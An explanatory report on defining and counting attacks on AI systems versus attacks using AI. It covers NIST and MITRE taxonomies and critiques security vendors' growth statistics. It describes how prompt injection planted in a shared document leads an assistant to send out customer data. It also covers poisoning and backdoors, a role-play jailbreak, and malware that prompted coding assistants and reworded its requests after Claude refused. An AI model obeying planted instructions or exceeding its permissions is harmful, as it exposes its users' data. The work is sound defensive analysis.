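# Attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI: definitions, counts and measured growth

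## Attacking an AI system and attacking with AI

Attackers use AI as a tool, and they also attack AI systems. Security reports call both "AI attacks", which makes it hard to tell what a rise in their number means.

A criminal who has a chatbot write phishing emails, which pose as a bank or a colleague to get the reader's password, is attacking with AI. The victim is an employee who may never have used an AI product. A criminal can attack an AI system by adding a line of text to a document on a company's shared drive, telling any AI assistant that reads the document to look up the customer list and send it to an outside address. When someone asks the assistant for a summary weeks later, it follows the planted line and sends out the list. The criminal may well have typed that line by hand, without using AI.

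These cases differ in what the attacker targets and what the attacker uses. An *attack on an AI system* is an attack whose target is a model or the data, software, servers, agents or access keys that make it work. An *attack using AI* is an attack in which the attacker uses AI as a tool, whatever the target. "Target" here means the thing the attacker manipulates, breaks into or takes, which may not be what the attacker ultimately wants. In the shared-drive case, the target is the assistant, because the criminal manipulates it to get a customer list.

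The answer to one question doesn't fix the answer to the other, so there are four combinations:

| | The attacker uses AI | The attacker does not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The target is an AI system** | A fraudster generates a fake face to get past an AI identity check | A criminal types instructions into a shared document, and a company's assistant leaks data |
| **The target is something else** | A criminal has a chatbot write phishing mail to employees | A criminal guesses the password to a mail server |

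Attacks on AI systems fill the top row and attacks using AI fill the left column. The fake face belongs to both, so adding the counts for the two categories would count it twice. Attackers do use fake faces in practice, and MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacker behaviour from a US non-profit research organisation, has an entry for deepfakes (synthetic images, video or audio) made both to deceive people and to evade biometric identity checks. Other cases are harder to place, such as stealing access to a paid model or copying a model through its answers.

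### The AI pipeline and what attackers want from it

The AI pipeline is the training data, model files, software packages, servers, interfaces, and connected tools and agents used to produce and run an AI system. An attacker can want something different from each part.

Developers of large models collect training data from across the web, so an attacker can reach it without breaking into anything. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that an attacker can buy some of the domains on the list and replace the pages. This is called poisoning, which means tampering with a model's training data, or with the model itself, so that the model later misbehaves. For example, the attacker might want a coding assistant to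 suggest insecure code. Training data can also be worth stealing, because it holds medical records or because its owner paid a lot to collect and label it.

A model file holds the parameters, the numbers that training produced. Anyone who steals it can run the model without paying its owner. Many companies build on models that somebody else trained, so an attacker can also tamper with a model and offer it to them. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which hidden behaviour planted in a model survived further training by its new users.

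AI systems also run on a great deal of ordinary software, most of it from third parties. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker compromises a component to reach everyone who installs it. In AI systems, these components also include datasets, ready-made models and plug-ins.

Servers give attackers computing power, a view of the data passing through, and a way into the rest of the network. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran decoy AI servers and recorded, among other activity, attempts to make them mine cryptocurrency, which uses a server's computing power but not its AI model.

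The interface is the chat window or programming connection through which people send requests. An attacker using it may want forbidden output, fragments of the training data, or the hidden instructions a developer has written for the model. Those instructions can take expertise to write, but for certain combinations of model and dataset, researchers extracted more than 60% of them with a small set of fixed queries. Other attackers send requests that take a lot of computation to answer, which slows the service for everyone else. Attackers can also use stolen access keys and login cookies to send requests in another person's name, and sometimes to read that person's past conversations.

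The possible damage from attacks on AI systems has grown most visibly with tools and agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as searching files or sending email. MITRE notes that agents commonly hold more permissions than a standard user account. An attacker who can steer an agent can use those permissions to collect passwords from a document store or delete files.

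### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

NIST published the taxonomy, numbered AI 100-2 E2025, in March 2025. It covers adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning systems. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks that look more like ordinary hacking, including attacks on the platforms where AI runs, to older cybersecurity taxonomies. An intruder who enters an AI server through an unpatched web component has attacked an AI system in the sense defined above, but NIST's taxonomy doesn't cover that intruder or the cryptocurrency miners. A count based on the NIST classes will be lower than one based on the wider definition, probably by a lot, because ordinary intrusion requires no knowledge of machine learning.

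Within that scope, NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks along five dimensions. The first is the type of system, which is either predictive (it labels or scores its input, as a spam filter does) or generative (it produces text, images or other content). The second is the stage at which the attack happens, either training or deployment. The third is the attacker's goal, which may be to keep others from using the system (availability), to make it give wrong results that suit the attacker (integrity), or to get at restricted information (privacy). Generative systems add a fourth possible goal, misuse, which means getting around the owner's limits on what the system will produce. The fourth dimension is capability, or what the attacker controls: some of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, documents that the model will read, or only the ability to send queries. The fifth is knowledge,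 which ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows the whole system, to "black-box", where the attacker knows little or nothing about its inner workings.

In these terms, planting the document is an attack on a generative system at the deployment stage. The criminal aims to breach privacy and controls a resource that the model reads. The attack could be black-box, since the criminal may not need to know which model the company has bought.

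The main classes of attack on predictive AI are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Evasion alters an input so that a trained model makes a wrong prediction, often with changes that people don't notice. Researchers have used it to make image classifiers label stop signs as speed limit signs. Poisoning takes place during training. The first examples, from 2006 and 2008, targeted software that generates signatures for computer worms and software that filters spam. In a variant called a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to respond to a secret trigger and later includes the trigger in an input. This is the only attack in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the later input. In privacy attacks, the attacker queries the model to reconstruct training records, to find out whether a particular person's record was among them, or to learn about the model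 itself.

Poisoning and privacy attacks also apply to generative AI, but its distinctive class of attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a language model will read it, written to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. This works because an assistant receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents the system has fetched as one stretch of text, with no separate channel to mark which parts are commands and which are material to read. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs commands that an attacker has typed into a form. The attacker is the user in direct prompt injection, while in indirect prompt injection the attacker plants the text in a web page, email or file for someone else's assistant to read.

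The taxonomy has a heading for supply-chain attacks, but it covers only poisoned data and poisoned models. A malicious software package that steals passwords from AI developers falls under the older taxonomies.

The classes overlap. NIST's index lists prompt injection under all four goals because the same technique can crash a service, distort its answers, leak its data or unlock forbidden output. Misuse can also fall into more than one category in the table above. A criminal who talks a chatbot out of its restrictions (a jailbreak) and then has it write malware has first attacked an AI system and then attacked with AI.

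In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues count more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning posted to a single preprint site between 2021 and July 2024. This count measures how much researchers study these attacks, and the taxonomy includes no estimate of how often criminals carry them out.

### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS organises attacks by what attackers do during an operation. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of hacking behaviour, and kept its terms. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at each step, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The July 2026 data have sixteen tactics. Most come from ATT&CK, including reconnaissance, initial access, persistence, credential access, lateral movement and exfiltration. Gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it are the two tactics specific to AI.

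The shared-drive case involves several of these. The criminal starts with reconnaissance, looking for a place where outsiders can leave text that an assistant will later read. ATLAS lists planting that text as a technique, with email, shared document systems and service-desk tickets as likely places. Indirect prompt injection occurs when the assistant opens the file, and exfiltration occurs when the customer list leaves the company.

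MITRE ATLAS covers attacks both with and against AI, as Elzer and colleagues note. MITRE's own description is narrower. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) calls it a knowledge base of techniques "targeting AI-enabled systems". But ATLAS also includes spearphishing (phishing aimed at a chosen person) by a language model and phishing with cloned voices. Another entry covers malicious commands that a model writes during an attack. Its example is LAMEHUG, malware from the hacking group APT28 that called a model hosted on Hugging Face, a public repository of models. None of these techniques requires the target to be an AI system. The counts in a report that "maps to ATLAS" could therefore cover attacks on AI, attacks that use AI, or both.

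ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the grades: "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. In the July 2026 data, direct prompt injection is Realized, but indirect prompt injection, the kind in the shared-drive case, is only Demonstrated. Grades depend on which incidents have reached MITRE and how its staff filed them, so a Demonstrated grade is weak evidence that no attacker has used the technique. The grades are still a useful check on writing that treats every listed technique as an everyday threat.

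In autumn 2025 the catalogue had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. By August 2026 it had 101 and 77, according to *What is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), a guide from the security company Expel. Both counts rose by more than half, but they don't measure the number of attacks. Over roughly the same period, MITRE moved to monthly releases and made it easier for outsiders to submit entries. A project with sixteen organisations, including CrowdStrike, also contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, many of them about agents. Some of the new entries surely reflect new attacker behaviour, but the totals don't show how many.

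The division between MITRE's two catalogues also doesn't match the division between attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI. ATT&CK, the general catalogue, has begun to cover AI too. The security company Positive Technologies reported that version 19 added a technique for attackers who consult public AI services while planning. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists both "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" among the additions in version 20, released in October.

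### Secure, Defend, Thwart

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary NIST draft from December 2025 for security managers, distinguishes protecting AI systems from resisting attacks that use AI. It applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI and divides the work into three areas. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, their supply chains, and the other systems and data they rely on. "Defend" covers using AI to protect an organisation, for example by sifting security alerts. "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI, and the draft's examples are personalised phishing and deepfakes, AI-written malware designed to evade detection, and agents that run whole phases of an intrusion.

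Secure thus corresponds to the top row of the table and Thwart to the left column. Secure also covers the servers and infrastructure that the adversarial machine learning taxonomy leaves out, so NIST's two documents differ on what counts as an attack on AI.

Where possible, the draft gives each of the framework's 106 desired outcomes a separate priority for each area, from 1 (most urgent) to 3 (least urgent). Knowing which services the organisation depends on gets a 1 for Secure, a 2 for Defend and a 3 for Thwart. Setting and updating the organisation's tolerance for risk gets a 2 for Secure and Defend and a 1 for Thwart. The ratings may change, and Megas and colleagues call them subjective. Still, they show that experts give the same organisation different advice depending on which kind of "AI attack" worries it.

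NIST has not finished the profile. It held three working sessions in April and May 2026 and is still reviewing comments. The project page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile* and uses "Super Intelligence" where the draft used "Artificial Intelligence", but the three-part division is unchanged.

### Different victims, defences and measurements

An attack that uses AI can target anyone with an inbox, including a company that has never bought an AI product. An attack on an AI system can only affect those who use one, so the number of possible victims grows as companies adopt AI. The number of these attacks can therefore rise even if each system is no more likely to be attacked than before.

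The defences differ too. Against AI-written phishing, Megas and colleagues recommend better staff training and stronger, automated email and authentication security, which is largely what organisations already do about phishing. These measures would not have stopped the planted document, because no employee was deceived and no password was stolen. Defences inside the model help only somewhat. Vassilev and colleagues report that current models remain highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection. They suggest that designers assume a model will produce malicious output once it is exposed to a malicious actor, and limit what it can read and do accordingly. In the shared-drive case, that would mean letting the assistant summarise a file but not send customer data outside the company.

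An attack on an AI system leaves traces at the target, such as requests in a server's logs or planted text in a document, but the evidence that an attack used AI is usually on the attacker's side. A phishing email written by a chatbot may look just like one written by a fluent human, and the recipient has no way to check. Megas and colleagues expect many AI-enabled attacks to go undetected for now. The company that runs the chatbot, however, can see what its users ask for. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) worked from the company's side in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, spending a year investigating how attackers use AI and sorting the cases by ATT&CK technique. Their material can show what attackers ask a model to do, but it isn't a count of compromised AI systems. A decoy AI server records every request sent to it, but its records usually don't show whether a person or a chatbot wrote the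 script that sent them.

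## Attacks that fit both categories

Some attacks are hard to place because the attacker both targets an AI system and uses one, others because AI is only loosely involved. Whether they count as attacks on AI depends on the rule. Under a *narrow rule*, the attack must exploit how a model learns from data or turns an input into an output. This is close to the scope of NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy. Under a *broad rule*, which matches the definition given earlier, an attack on any part of the AI pipeline counts, including the servers and keys.

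Other classifications draw similar lines. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), written for auditors, puts security and misuse under one heading but separates AI-specific attacks, conventional security weaknesses in AI infrastructure, and harmful misuse. The narrow rule roughly covers the first group, and the broad rule covers the first two. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, assigns each attack one class, based on the mechanism that made it work, and records the target and impact separately. When an incident has several steps, the reviewers first decide whether it was one attack or several, which helps with some of the cases below.

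### Malware that gives orders to the victim's AI tool

In August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript software. The malware stole access tokens from developers' machines. It also looked for command-line AI assistants from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and prompted any it found to search the disk for files worth stealing.

This can be called an attack on AI because an outsider took control of an agent, tried to switch off its permission checks and used its access against its owner. The attacker also had to deal with the models' safeguards. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests, and the attacker changed the instructions during the campaign.

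But the malware was already running on the machine. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* presents the trick as a development of "living off the land", in which intruders abuse trusted programs that are already installed. An assistant that obeys whoever runs it behaves much like a command shell, which isn't usually described as the victim. The AI step also added little. Wiz found that the assistants stole data in under a quarter of cases. The files they found held fewer than 100 valid secrets, while the whole attack leaked more than 2,000.

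Under the broad rule, this is both an attack on an AI system and an attack using AI, because the attacker manipulated the assistant and used it as a tool. The narrow rule excludes it if the malware only gives the assistant instructions, but would include a version that had to trick the model into complying. The security company CrowdStrike has classified it both ways. The company's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) lists its figure of more than 90 affected customers under "AI-enhanced threats", while its press release (2026) presents the same cases as attackers exploiting AI systems themselves. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also has an entry on the attack.

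### LLMjacking

The cloud security company Sysdig coined "LLMjacking" in May 2024 for the use of stolen cloud credentials to run a victim's paid AI models. The victim gets the bill, which Sysdig estimated could reach $46,000 a day. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) extends the term to model servers that their owners have left open to the internet without a password. In June 2026, Clark's team at Sysdig watched someone connect an open server to an automated hacking tool, which used the server's model to make decisions at each stage. The tool's only targets were practice systems, and its author's intentions are unclear.

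In LLMjacking, the thief wants to use the model. The theft counts under the broad rule because the keys and computing power that run the model are part of the pipeline. The best objection is that the model works as it should when someone presents a valid key, and that criminals were stealing cloud accounts for their computing power well before there were language models to run on them. The narrow rule excludes LLMjacking on these grounds.

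Stealing access to an AI model is an attack on an AI system. It is also an attack using AI if the thief has the model write scam messages, but not if the thief only resells the access.

Security companies classify these cases inconsistently. CrowdStrike planted cloud credentials in a public code repository, and an intruder used them to try to call a Claude model in seven cloud regions. The company's report lists this under AI-enhanced threats rather than threats to AI systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) puts a related practice, automatically creating accounts to get around usage limits, under "AI as a Tool". CrowdStrike's (2026) announcement of its later *Threat Hunting Report* lists the abuse of companies' models, including one campaign that sent nearly 200,000 model requests in two minutes, under a heading that describes AI as a tool, a target and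 a force multiplier.

### Jailbreaks

Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a hacking group that tried to get around Gemini's restrictions by telling it to act as a security expert and then asking for help finding flaws in router software.

Jailbreaks exploit the way a model interprets text, so they count as attacks on AI systems even under the narrow rule. The objection to counting them is that a jailbreaker can use their own account, without breaking into anything or disrupting the service for anyone else. The harm falls on the people who later receive the resulting malware or scam, which makes the jailbreak look more like preparation for a crime than an attack in itself.

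Most of the overlap disappears if the jailbreak and the later crime are counted as separate attacks, which is how *Agents of Chaos* handles compound cases. If the criminal never sends out the malware, only the jailbreak counts.

Published categories rarely make this split. Google's researchers put jailbreaks under "AI as a Tool", while CrowdStrike discusses them in its chapter on threats to AI systems. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) has a "Misuse" class that contains jailbreaking, prompt injection, deepfakes and disinformation. A total for that class would mix attacks on models with output that users got just by asking for it.

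The number of jailbreaks is also a poor guide to how much criminals use AI, because criminals can download models that don't need jailbreaking. Elzer and colleagues describe "abliterated" models, whose parameters someone has altered so that they no longer refuse requests.

### Model extraction through paid access

Model extraction means copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk. It is called distillation when the answers are used to train another model. A company can do this as a paying customer, by sending a very large number of questions and training its own model to give similar answers. It doesn't need to steal a password or get past a safeguard, and any single request may look like ordinary use. Seen this way, extraction is a breach of the seller's terms and a legal matter.

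The opposing argument is that the customer paid for answers but took a copy of the model. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, classifies extraction as a privacy attack because it compromises confidentiality "even when the system functions normally". *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* lists extraction among AI-specific attacks. Extraction works because a model's answers reveal what the model has learned, so it meets both rules. Producing another model does not by itself make extraction an attack that uses AI.

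Companies that sell access to models publish counts of extraction based on their own records. A security company that counts break-ins would miss extraction because it doesn't involve a break-in.

### Ordinary flaws in AI software

Microsoft (2026) investigated break-ins on servers running LiteLLM, which passes requests from a company's applications to model providers; RAGFlow, which finds documents for a model to read; and Kestra, which automates workflows. It judged that the attackers probably got in through exposed software in each case. They installed cryptocurrency miners on the LiteLLM and Kestra servers and, in the LiteLLM case, also removed rival miners' scheduled tasks.

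Mining doesn't require a model, so any web server would presumably have suited the same intruder. People use Kestra to automate all sorts of work, so whether a break-in there even involves an AI system depends on what the owner was running.

The best reason to count these cases is that the attackers also sought keys to AI models. On the LiteLLM server, they collected keys to model providers and copied database tables of model settings and access keys. On the RAGFlow server, where Microsoft saw no miner, they altered the program to capture any model key that a user entered later. They had written that code specifically for those AI products. Sysdig points out that a single AI application can hold model keys, cloud keys and database logins.

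The broad rule includes all three break-ins and the narrow rule includes none. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents that involve AI agents, cites research showing that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise to sophisticated attacks on the model itself. The choice of rule therefore probably makes a large difference to real totals. CrowdStrike uses something like the broad rule, since its chapter on threats to AI systems includes a ransomware group that exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building agents.

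Some of these attacks also use AI. The security company Oligo reported in November 2025 that attackers were using code written by a language model to help mine cryptocurrency on hijacked clusters of Ray, software that spreads AI computing over many machines. Microsoft also saw code with features typical of AI-generated programs, but drew no conclusion about who or what wrote it.

### Malware disguised as AI apps

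An employee who tries to download a ChatGPT app at work may instead get a program that steals passwords. The program need not contain any AI. *Inside the 2026 SMB threat landscape* (2026), by the security company Kaspersky, reports 33,352 attacks of this kind on small and medium-sized businesses from January to April 2026, almost five times as many as a year earlier. The figure counts detections of malicious or unwanted programs posing as one of five AI services, and is based on data from business customers who agreed to share it. According to Kaspersky's June press release (2026), the programs posed as ChatGPT in 42% of cases, Claude in 24% and DeepSeek in 20%.

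That release treated the AI brands as bait. In August, Kaspersky's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* (2026) repeated the figure and drew from it the new conclusion that the more people use AI services, "the more attempts there will be to attack them". The next day, Gibson's *AI vulnerabilities grew 10-fold in the first half of this year* (2026) reprinted the sentence almost word for word.

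The count doesn't support that conclusion, because a fake ChatGPT installer does nothing to ChatGPT. Over the same four months, Kaspersky blocked 414,736 attacks disguised as communication apps, more than twelve times the count for fake AI apps, and did not present them as attacks on Zoom or WhatsApp. The best argument for including fake AI apps is that they exploit people's trust in AI and find their victims through demand for AI tools. CrowdStrike covers them in its chapter on threats to AI systems, though it says they are "not directly targeting" generative AI. Under either rule, the count contains no attacks on AI systems, but it is useful as a measure of how well AI brands work as bait.

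Most of the fivefold rise in detections came from each fake being detected more often. The number of different malicious files rose by only 21%, to just over 1,100, while detections per file rose from about seven to roughly 30. More people may have been looking for AI apps, or criminals may have distributed the files more widely. The published numbers can't separate these explanations.

Readers also can't check the rise against Kaspersky's 2025 report, because it covered twelve apps, only two of them AI services, and gave a total for affected users instead of attacks. In a wider count, Kaspersky (2026) found more than 92,000 attacks disguised as AI services worldwide by early May. That count probably overlaps with the 33,352, so the two shouldn't be added.

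Malware disguised as AI software can also be a real attack on an AI system. Kaspersky blocked hundreds of fake copies of OpenClaw, an AI agent, but someone who installs a fake copy may never have had an agent to attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes malicious "skills", which are add-ons for the real OpenClaw that contain hidden code. Installing one compromises a working agent, so it counts as an attack on an AI system under the broad rule. A keyword search for "OpenClaw malware" would find both the fake copies and the malicious skills.

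### Ten incidents under the two rules

The incidents in this table are invented. The last column records whether the attacker used AI as a tool.

| Incident | Narrow rule | Broad rule | Uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an emailed invoice makes an assistant forward customer records | Yes | Yes | No |
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot, has it write malware and sends the malware out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
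| A rival firm collects two million answers from a paid model to train its own | Yes | Yes | No |
| Malware orders the coding assistant on a laptop to list files with passwords | No | Yes | Yes |
| A thief uses a stolen key to have a firm's paid model write scam messages | No | Yes | Yes |
| An intruder mines cryptocurrency on an unpatched AI server | No | Yes | No |
| A tampered AI software package steals cloud keys from developers | No | Yes | No |
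| A gang exploits a flaw in an agent-building tool to deploy ransomware | No | Yes | No |
| A fake ChatGPT installer infects an accountant's computer | No | No | No |
| An employee gives up a mail password to a phishing email written by a chatbot | No | No | Yes |
| **Total** | **3** | **8** | **4** |

Three incidents count as attacks on AI under the narrow rule and eight under the broad rule. A press release could call all ten "AI-related attacks". Adding the eight attacks on AI systems to the four that use AI gives twelve, but this counts three incidents twice. The mix of incidents is made up, so the gap between three and eight is not an estimate of the real gap. If attackers favour ordinary methods as strongly as *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests, the real gap is probably wider.

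The choice of rule also affects measured growth. If the next year brings five fake installers instead of one and nothing else changes, the loose total rises from ten to fourteen, while the broad and narrow totals stay the same. If the four extra incidents are instead break-ins at AI servers for mining, the broad total rises by half, from eight to twelve, and the narrow total stays at three. The loose total is fourteen in both cases, so a reader who sees only that number can't tell whether attacks on AI systems grew by half or not at all.

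## Intrusions observed by security companies

Many of the growth rates quoted for AI attacks come from companies that sell protection against intrusions. Their software runs inside customers' networks, so they see break-ins that outside researchers can't. They also decide what to count, and outsiders can't repeat the count because the records are private.

### From a customer's laptop to a yearly total

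Suppose a developer installs a tampered AI package that copies the keys to her employer's paid models. Her laptop has a security company's sensor, a program that records which programs start, which files they open and which addresses they contact. The sensor sends these records, called telemetry, to the security company. Without a sensor, the theft would probably never enter the security company's figures. Some intruders deliberately stay on machines that lack one. CrowdStrike describes a 2025 break-in in which the group Scattered Spider copied a company's database of user accounts within three hours and touched only one machine with a sensor. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 625,000 customer organisations, lists short-lived virtual machines and unmanaged developer computers as common blind spots in monitoring AI agents.

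Software then has to pick out the theft from everything else the sensors record. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which covers the year to June 2026, the company analyses 7 trillion events a day and finds more than 14 million leads a day, or activity that may deserve a closer look. It sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year, so roughly one lead in 140,000 results in a notification. Sophos describes similar filtering, which reduced 11.8 trillion events over two weeks to 81,573 alerts rated high or critical. Because the filters discard so much, a small adjustment could noticeably change the final count, and the filters change all the time. For example, CrowdStrike's hunters fed more than a million new detections and possible preventions into its product over the year.

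Next, an analyst decides what happened, which often takes some inference. In the LLMjacking campaign that sent nearly 200,000 model requests in two minutes, CrowdStrike's analysts saw requests of widely varying length going to many models. They judged that the thief was probably passing on requests from the thief's own customers.

If analysts can link the theft of the developer's keys to a known group, they add it to that group's record. CrowdStrike tracks more than 290 named groups and more than 150 clusters of activity that don't yet meet its standard for a name. It may also give a group a label, such as "AI-enabled". At the end of the year, the company counts the attacks under each label and compares the total with the previous year's.

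The comparison is fair only if CrowdStrike watched equally closely in both years. In 2025, it extended its threat-hunting service to log data from other companies' products. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report Executive Summary* (2026) attributes that year's increase in identified cloud attacks partly to the company's own cloud hunting. The count would also rise if CrowdStrike gained customers or existing customers installed more AI. Sophos cites a finding by the security company BeyondTrust that the number of active AI agents in business networks rose by 467% in a year. According to CrowdStrike's method note for the August report, the figures come from proprietary intelligence and some may cover only part of the year.

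This way of counting is also more likely to include some attacks on AI systems than others. CrowdStrike's hunters look for what intruders do once inside a network, so they have a good chance of catching a software package that steals model keys from a laptop. But a jailbreak, or the bulk copying of a model through a paid account, happens on the model provider's servers and may leave nothing for a customer's sensor to record.

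### Attacks by AI-enabled adversaries

In February 2026, CrowdStrike reported that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", its label for groups it tracks and judges to use AI in their operations, rose by 89% between 2024 and 2025. The figure covers these groups' attacks on any target, not only on AI systems.

The wording soon became looser. The subheading of CrowdStrike's February press release begins "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%", which moves the label from the attacker to the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* (2026) opens by saying that AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled, and gives the original wording a paragraph later. In August, CrowdStrike repeated the 89% and added that attackers had used AI to "directly target AI infrastructure", which made a figure about attackers' tools sound partly like one about attacks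 on AI. The February release also changed the meaning of another figure. The full report says that the number of flaws attackers exploited before public disclosure rose by 42%, while the release says that attackers exploited 42% of flaws before disclosure.

CrowdStrike's chapter on AI doesn't give a rule for labelling a group AI-enabled, the number of groups with the label, or the number of attacks in 2024 or 2025. A chart lists four groups, what each did with AI, and how much its incidents changed between those years. For Punk Spider, a ransomware group that ran AI-generated scripts, the chart shows a rise of 134%. Elsewhere, the report gives the same rise for all the Punk Spider intrusions CrowdStrike observed, which numbered 198 in 2025. This suggests that CrowdStrike counts every intrusion by a labelled group, whether or not anyone found AI in that intrusion.

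If so, all of a group's attacks can be counted even if it has used AI very little. The chart includes Fancy Bear, CrowdStrike's name for APT28, because of its LAMEHUG malware. CrowdStrike considers LAMEHUG an experiment that made the group no more effective.

A single active group could also change the total substantially. The chart includes Famous Chollima, a North Korean group whose members get hired for remote jobs under false identities. They use AI to invent the applicants and then to do the work. The group's activity more than doubled in 2025, and in the year to June 2026 it accounted for 44% of the intrusions CrowdStrike saw in the technology sector. CrowdStrike doesn't publish the group's share of the 89% figure, but if it is close to that large, North Korean job fraud accounts for much of the rise in "AI-enabled attacks".

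#### How relabelling could produce the same figure

The total can also grow because CrowdStrike labels more groups as AI users. In an invented example where every group attacks at a constant rate, the groups that analysts know use AI carry out 500 attacks in year one. In year two, analysts find AI-written scripts on the servers of several other groups, which carry out 445 attacks a year. The total rises to 945.

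| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by groups labelled from the start | 500 | 500 |
| Attacks by groups labelled only in year two | 445 | 445 |
| All attacks | 945 | 945 |
| **Published total for "AI-enabled" groups** | **500** | **945** |

The published total rises by 89%, from 500 to 945, although the number of attacks is the same in both years. The newly labelled groups may have used AI all along without anyone noticing.

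There is some evidence that CrowdStrike didn't count this way. Its chart compares the same groups in both years, and the company introduces the 89% in its executive summary by saying that most attackers who took up AI increased their attack volume. Both are consistent with the company making one list of groups and counting their attacks in 2024 and 2025, and if it did, the relabelling objection fails.

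A fixed list of groups can still mislead if the company draws it up from evidence gathered in the later year, because analysts have more chances to detect AI use in groups that attack often. Suppose ten groups each carry out 50 attacks in year one and 100 in year two, while another ten each carry out 100 and then 50. The total is 1,500 in both years. In year two, analysts find AI use in eight of the busier groups and two of the quieter ones. Attacks by those ten groups rose 50%, from 600 to 900, only because analysts mostly detected AI use in groups whose attacks had increased.

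To answer both objections, the company could use only evidence from year one to decide which groups to label as AI users, then follow those groups through year two, including any that stop attacking. It would publish the number of groups and attacks, along with the same figures for groups without the label. If attacks by the labelled groups grew much faster, that would be decent evidence that attackers who use AI are becoming more active. It wouldn't show that AI was the cause, since growing groups may have more money and staff to try new tools. To support a claim about "AI-enabled *attacks*", the company would need to label each attack and apply the same standard of proof in both years.

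### The count of 90 organisations

CrowdStrike's other prominent February figure does concern attacks on AI. In the executive summary, under the heading "AI has become a target", CrowdStrike reports that attackers injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations. These are the customers affected by the Nx malware, which sent instructions to the AI assistants it found on developers' machines.

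The full report says only that CrowdStrike responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the malicious code. Some of those systems may not have had an AI assistant installed, so the number of organisations where an AI tool received a malicious prompt could be lower than 90. The number across all companies is presumably higher, because the count includes only CrowdStrike's customers.

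There is no 2024 figure to compare with the 90 organisations, and one wouldn't help much. All 90 come from a single campaign in August 2025, so any growth rate would depend on whether a similar campaign occurred in the year before or after. The 89% increase applies only to attackers who use AI, but the February press release gives the two figures in consecutive paragraphs, and a hurried reader could easily conclude that attacks on AI nearly doubled.

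The rest of CrowdStrike's chapter on threats to AI systems consists of cases. CrowdStrike reports that "numerous" attackers exploited the flaw in Langflow, and that someone published a fake connector for AI agents that forwarded users' emails to the attacker. Attackers also hid a prompt in a phishing email to confuse an AI system that sorts mail, though CrowdStrike adds that such tricks have not yet worked consistently at scale. The cases are evidence that these attacks happen, but they don't include a total to compare with another year.

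### Shares of techniques and detection leads

In the August report, CrowdStrike sorted the AI-related behaviour it had seen into MITRE ATLAS categories, and "AI Model Access" made up 16% of the observed techniques. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) uses the figure to support the claim that attackers are now probing AI infrastructure directly.

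The 16% is a share of techniques, and one attack can involve many. An LLMjacker, for example, might use a stolen account, call a model and run up the victim's bill, which would count as three techniques. The share of attacks could therefore be much higher or much lower than 16%.

The total also combines attacks that use AI with attacks on AI systems, because CrowdStrike mapped "both AI-enabled and AI-targeted operations". Attackers most often used AI to generate malicious programs or commands, which doesn't require the target to be an AI system. Even the AI Model Access category is ambiguous. CrowdStrike describes it as techniques that give an attacker "some level of access" to a model, but doesn't specify whose model it was or whether the attacker stole the access.

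A change in the share would not reliably show growth either. Suppose analysts record 100 techniques in one year, 16 of them model access. The next year, they record 24 cases of model access, but the other techniques double from 84 to 168 because attackers use AI more for everything else. Model access has risen by half, but its share has fallen from 16% to 12.5%. CrowdStrike evidently has the raw counts, and a separate yearly count of attacks on AI systems would be far more informative than the share.

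CrowdStrike describes another August figure, on "AI agent-triggered detection leads", in three different ways. The full report says these leads are now running at 2.5 times the rate of human-triggered ones, which compares their levels. The press release says they "grew at 2.5x the rate", which compares their growth. If human-triggered leads rose from 100 to 110 and agent-triggered leads from 100 to 125, the agent-triggered leads would have grown 2.5 times as fast but would be only 14% more numerous. The company's blog post says agents produce "2.5x more" leads than manual activity.

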